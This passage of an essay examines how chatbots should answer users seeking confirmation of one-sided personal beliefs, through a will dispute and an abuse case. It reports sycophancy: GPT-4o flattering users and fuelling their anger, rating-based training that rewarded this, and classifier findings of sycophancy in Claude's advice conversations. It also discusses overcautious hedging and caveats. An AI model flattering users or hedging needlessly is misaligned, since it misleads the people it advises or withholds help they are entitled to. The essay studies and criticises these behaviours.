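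| Wu and colleagues | Facts and opinions | Hedged, plain, emphatic | Change in belief |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | Soft and hard agreement, objective, ordinary | Change in opinion and confidence |
| Yu and Rau | Personal and work conflicts | Five levels of support | Opinion of the AI |
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Agreement, criticism | Feeling in the right, willingness to repair |
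| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Personal matters | Agreement, neutral, challenging | Where people seek advice, views of self and others |

None of these experiments measured what people believed after receiving hedged agreement about a quarrel of their own, and no published experiment seems to have done so. The claim that conditions and named gaps would protect the man better than a confidence score therefore rests on reasoning about what he can learn from each hedge, not on a direct test.

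Researchers could run one by asking people to describe a real quarrel and rate how right they think they are, then showing them a supportive reply, either plain or with one of the four hedges. The replies should be equally long, since length affects confidence. If plain agreement raised people's ratings by half a standard deviation and a hedge removed a third of that, the study would need about 570 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should also ask participants a few weeks later whether they had sought out the other side of the story, because a hedge that names a gap in the chatbot's information could prompt the man to ring the solicitor the next morning even if he was just as sure of his sister's guilt that evening.

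## How should a chatbot answer when asked to confirm a contested personal belief?

Suppose the man in the will dispute types: "My sister moved in with our mother, and within a year Mum had changed her will and left her nearly everything. She pressured her, didn't she?"

The chatbot could agree: "Yes. She moved in, got your mother on her own and had the will changed. You have every right to be furious."

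It could stay neutral: "Inheritance disputes can be very painful, and there are usually two sides. Only you can decide what you believe happened."

It could contradict him: "No. You have no evidence of pressure. Parents often leave more to the child who looks after them."

Or it could give a fuller answer:

> "I'm sorry about your mother. It must have been hard to learn about the will from a solicitor. A new will made in her last year, while your sister was living with her, is a fair reason to ask questions. But it doesn't show pressure, because things would look much the same if your mother had decided to reward your sister for looking after her. I'd guess that's how your sister sees it. I don't know who arranged the appointment with the solicitor, or whether your mother was alone for it. The solicitor's file may record both, so I'd ask about it before accusing your sister of anything."

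### What the short replies are worth

If the man is 60 per cent sure when he asks, the chatbot's agreement should raise his confidence to only about 63 per cent, using the earlier likelihood ratio of 1.125. The chatbot's wording suggests far more certainty. It also adds a detail he never gave, that his sister got their mother alone, which he could easily come to treat as something he knew.

The neutral reply deserves no weight if the chatbot answers every family quarrel this way, because it would then give the same reply whether or not the man is right. He should stay at 60 per cent. But Cheng and colleagues noticed that people often take neutral replies as approval. Suppose the man assumes that a chatbot would have objected to a weak case, and so thinks a neutral reply is twice as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. He then goes from 60 to 75 per cent on no evidence. Telling him "Only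 you can decide what you believe happened" may encourage this, because it treats a question of fact as a matter of choice.

A chatbot that contradicts the user relies on the same one-sided story as one that agrees with him, though contradiction may tempt a developer who is worried about sycophancy. The claim that he has no evidence is also wrong, because the timing of the will is weak evidence. A chatbot trained to push back on everyone will also contradict the sister when she gives her version, so both siblings will be told they are wrong. The useful part of this reply is the remark about parents who leave more to the child who looks after them.

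### How the fuller reply works

The sympathy at the start acknowledges a feeling without endorsing his claim, so it should leave his belief about his sister where it was.

The sister's likely explanation makes the biggest difference. Suppose the man would have put the chance that she was pressuring their mother at 25 per cent before he heard about the will. He thinks such a will would follow in 90 per cent of cases with pressure and 20 per cent of cases without it. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, which takes his odds from 1:3 to 1.5:1 and makes him 60 per cent sure. The chatbot then points out that a mother might well reward the daughter who looked after her, and he raises his 20 per cent estimate to 60. The ratio drops to 1.5 and his confidence to 33 per cent. His confidence falls without any new facts about what happened in the house, because he no longer reads too much into the ones he had.

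English judges reason in a similar way. In *Edwards v Edwards* (2007), Mr Justice Lewison held that a court can overturn a will for undue influence only if the facts are inconsistent with any other explanation, not merely consistent with undue influence. A chatbot can tell the man this with some confidence, and he can look it up.

The chatbot should make clear that it is only guessing at the sister's view. If she never helped their mother, the explanation is wrong, and the man can tell. Admitting what it doesn't know also shows him how little weight to give its opinion on the main question, while he can still rely on what it tells him about the law.

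Only the suggestion about the solicitor can lead him to new evidence. In England, someone who disputes a will can ask the solicitor who prepared it for a statement about how it was made, known as a *Larke v Nugus* request, after a court case. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the file would show the mother came alone and explained her reasons if she was pressured, and a 70 per cent chance if she wasn't. If the file shows this, his confidence that she was pressured falls from 33 per cent to about 13. If it doesn't, his confidence rises to about 57. No reply from the chatbot could justify a difference that large.

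One way to check a reply like this is to imagine the sister reading it. She might dislike it, but she would find no unsupported claims in it. If she described the same events herself, she would get much the same answer.

### What developers ask for

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Under the heading "Don't be sycophantic" in the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks for a "firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise". A model may empathise with a user's stance, but the facts in its answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. OpenAI also forbids white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" breaks this rule.

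These rules don't quite fit the man's question, because it has an objective answer that the model can't find out. The closest guidance lists reasons for uncertainty, including cases where a definitive answer depends on private information. OpenAI wants models to express such uncertainty in ordinary language and to use percentages only if the user or developer asks for them.

The examples of good replies are uneven. The recommended answer to the man who cheated expresses sympathy, declines to predict what his girlfriend will do, and offers "some general insights" without giving any, so it comes close to empty neutrality. The reply to a user who wants to stop talking to friends who "never understand me" is better. It briefly gives the friends' likely side, that they may still care even if they don't get it right away, and then suggests telling them how the user feels.

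OpenAI has since revised its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to questions that ask for confirmation, such as those ending "didn't she?" On 29 October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises two relevant values. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

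In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec and judges them similar in philosophy and in practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A quarrel described by only one of the people involved is a difficult case, because honesty, kindness and usefulness can each seem to require a different reply.

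Anthropic's comparable document for Claude, *Claude's Constitution*, covers the dangers of excessive caution in more detail. In it, Askell and Carlsmith rule out white lies, even about unwanted presents, and ask Claude to avoid sycophancy out of concern for users' long-term wellbeing. They also warn against "wishy-washy" answers, needless caveats, moralising, and condescension about what users can handle. They worry that a rule such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations could teach a model to care more about protecting itself than about the user.

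Askell and Carlsmith also allow Claude to keep an opinion to itself, as long as it doesn't deceive anyone. Claude could therefore decline to tell the man what it thought, but it could not let him think that it agreed with him.

### The GPT-4o update

Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. On 25 April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

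OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but had done harm in combination. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, which the company believed had weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. A user who is told he is right about his sister is likely to click thumbs-up, so the ratings would have rewarded the behaviour that the Model Spec prohibited. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' rules, quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that sycophancy was "something the Model Spec explicitly discourages".

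OpenAI could also have caught the problem before release, because some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But automated tests and a trial with a small share of users gave good results, so OpenAI released the update. None of the tests it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

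Anthropic's figures also show a gap between policy and behaviour. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company's analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of them, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The classifier assessed, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back and hold a position under challenge. It couldn't determine which users were right, so Claude may have been right to agree in some of the flagged relationship conversations, and may have given unwarranted agreement in a measured tone in some of the others.

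OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that the Model Spec is partly a target that its models may not yet meet. A developer could check whether a model meets it in family disputes by giving the model each side of many quarrels in separate chats and comparing the answers, as Klem and Peters did.

### Changes to models that researchers have tested

The fuller reply opens with sympathy, which a developer might try to produce by training a model to be warmer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the effects of such training in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They trained five models to write more warmly and compared each with its original version on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

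In the preprint of that paper, the warmer models gave wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to about 12 points when users mentioned being sad, and to about 11 when they stated a false belief along with the question. Models trained the same way to be colder didn't show a similar decline, so the warmth was probably responsible rather than the extra training in general.

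Cheng and colleagues found no sign that a warm tone made agreement more influential, but they varied the tone while keeping the verdict the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher changed how models were trained, and the models' answers changed along with their tone. A kind opening sentence may therefore do the user no harm, but training a model to write such sentences could make it more likely to take the user's side in the rest of the reply. A developer can check for this by sending a model the same dispute from a grieving user and from a calm one and comparing its assessments.

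Adding an instruction to a chatbot costs much less than retraining it. In an October 2026 simulation, Georgia Tech researchers found that an instruction reduced how often replies affirmed delusions. The simulation can't show whether real users would believe their delusions any less. AISI got better results from turning statements into questions than from telling models not to be sycophantic.

After finding that warning labels did little, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two other changes, neither of which the labels experiment tested. Models could include several perspectives in their replies, or they could act more like interviewers and ask questions that help users reason through the situation before getting any verdict. Interviewing would suit the man's case, because asking "Do you know who booked the appointment?" exposes a gap in what he knows without accusing him of anything. But a leading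 question such as "Did she stop your mother seeing friends?" suggests an accusation he may not have thought of, and the chatbot would still hear only his side.

The table shows how much of the advice in this section rests on experiments.

| Recommendation | Evidence from experiments | What rests on argument |
|---|---|---|
| Don't endorse a one-sided account | People felt more in the right after agreement than after criticism (Cheng and colleagues) | That agreement does more harm than a good neutral reply |
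| Turn the user's claim into a question before answering | Reduced sycophancy in the models AISI tested | That users end up with more accurate beliefs |
| Avoid empty neutrality | Readers often took neutral replies as approval | How far this shifts what they believe |
| Check that warmth hasn't brought agreement with it | Warmth training increased errors in five models | That it does the same in family quarrels |
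| Give the other person's likely view | Mixed: supportive replies tend to leave it out, but people blamed the other person no less after talking to a chatbot that offered several perspectives | That it corrects how users read their own evidence |
| Name what is missing and how to find out | None on people's own quarrels | All of it |
| Agree plainly when someone describes clear abuse | None | All of it |

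### Objections to the fuller reply

Many users find constant hedging useless, and developers have responded. OpenAI promised fewer unnecessary caveats in its March 2026 update to one of its models. The Model Spec of October 2025 ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. But this ranking alone doesn't show when a model should hedge.

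Suppose the five outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and that an answer has a probability *p* of being right. On average, a confident answer scores 4*p*, a hedged answer 1 + 2*p*, and no answer 2. A confident answer scores best when *p* is above 50 per cent and no answer scores best when it is below, so hedging never scores higher than both alternatives. Now suppose that a confident wrong answer does real damage and scores −4 instead of 0. A confident answer then averages 8*p* − 4, and hedging is best when *p* is between 50 and 83 per cent.

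So the objection is right about questions where a mistake would do little harm, such as what a solicitor's file usually contains. The chatbot should just answer those. But a confident mistake about whether the sister applied pressure could end the man's relationship with her. Nobody can estimate *p* for that question either, so the chatbot should give no verdict on it and be as definite as possible about everything else. In the fuller reply, the chatbot names two specific unknowns and tells him what to do about them, without reminding him that it is an AI or that every family is different.

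A harder objection is that withholding a verdict is paternalistic. The man is an adult who asked a direct question, and a good friend would tell him what they thought. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, a proposal for developers by the research organisation Forethought, treats the AI as an adviser, not a decision-maker, but says it should give a recommendation if users want one and it has enough context. OpenAI's October 2025 examples are more reserved. When a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, the recommended reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you."

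It would be paternalistic for the chatbot to hide an opinion for the man's own good. But it has no well-founded opinion about what happened in the house, and admitting this treats him as someone who can handle the truth. It does think he should contact the solicitor before he writes to his sister, and it should tell him so. If he wants to send the letter anyway, the Model Spec's approach seems right. The model briefly mentions that this may conflict with his longer-term goals and, once he understands the concern, respects his decision. If he presses for a best guess about his sister, the chatbot can give one and explain why it deserves little weight.

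Critics of balance are right that giving both sides can mislead when the facts are clear. The fuller reply includes the sister's explanation because it accounts for the facts about as well as the man's does. But suppose he also has a text message in which his sister tells their mother to sign the new will or go into a home. The sister's explanation doesn't account for that message, so the chatbot should tell him that it is strong evidence of pressure and that he should show it to a solicitor, instead of dwelling on how parents reward their carers. OpenAI has a similar rule against false neutrality where there is no real moral ambiguity, and its example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

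Some people rightly object that a grieving man needs comfort before analysis. If he writes that he can't go on, the chatbot should first ask about his safety and direct him to people who can help, and leave the will for later. But it can comfort him without judging whether his belief is true. Under the October 2025 guidance, models should start by acknowledging the feelings of someone in distress and avoid unrealistic reassurance. According to OpenAI's release notes for the same month, the aim when users express ungrounded beliefs is to acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas.

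Such a sentence needs careful wording. In one of OpenAI's examples, the recommended reply tells a user who hates their body that "those feelings are valid", but "valid" can mean either that a feeling is real or that it is deserved. If the chatbot tells the man that his anger is valid, he may take it to mean that his sister deserved it. "I can see how angry you are" acknowledges his anger without suggesting that she did.

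Finally, users tend to prefer agreement, so a company whose chatbot agrees with them less may lose them to a competitor. Askell and Carlsmith want people to return to Claude only as they would to a friend who does them good, and they accept reliance on it only where the person would endorse it on reflection. The man might enjoy being told today that he is right, but wish in a year that he had been told something else. That is a good reason to give the fuller reply, but the company may still lose users by giving it. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will solve the problem, and suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for sycophancy before release. The commercial cost may also be smaller than companies fear, since Yu and Rau's participants rated neutral replies and limited support highest for trust and competence.

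### When a chatbot should simply agree

Suppose a woman writes that her husband has slapped her twice this month, keeps her bank card, and tells her that she provokes him. She asks whether this is abuse or she is overreacting. The chatbot should tell her that it is abuse and that she didn't cause it.

By the definition used so far, hers is a contested personal belief, because her husband would dispute it and the chatbot can't check it. But she was there when he hit her, whereas the man was not there when his mother decided to change her will. The husband could deny the slaps, but no detail he added would make them acceptable. Her message already includes his likely view, that she provokes him, and a reply that treated that claim sympathetically would repeat what he uses to keep her with him.

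Hedging by mistake could also do more harm than agreeing by mistake. If the chatbot hedges and she is telling the truth, she may stay longer with a man who hits her. If it agrees and she has misdescribed what happened, the most likely result is a call to a helpline that she didn't need. That holds only if the rest of the reply is careful. The chatbot should ask whether she is safe now and tell her how to reach a domestic abuse service. It shouldn't urge her to leave tonight, because the period around leaving can be especially dangerous, and specialists can help her plan for it.

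Confirming a user's account of abuse is risky because abusive people sometimes describe themselves as the victim, and a chatbot can't tell from a message which partner is writing. It can limit the harm by agreeing only about the acts described. If a woman writes that her husband slapped her, the chatbot can say that being slapped by your husband is abuse, which is true whoever is writing. It shouldn't say that he is a narcissist who will never change, because that would be diagnosing someone it has never met. Helping her track his phone would be dangerous if her account were false. If she asks whether his mother has known about the abuse all along, the chatbot should say that it can't know.
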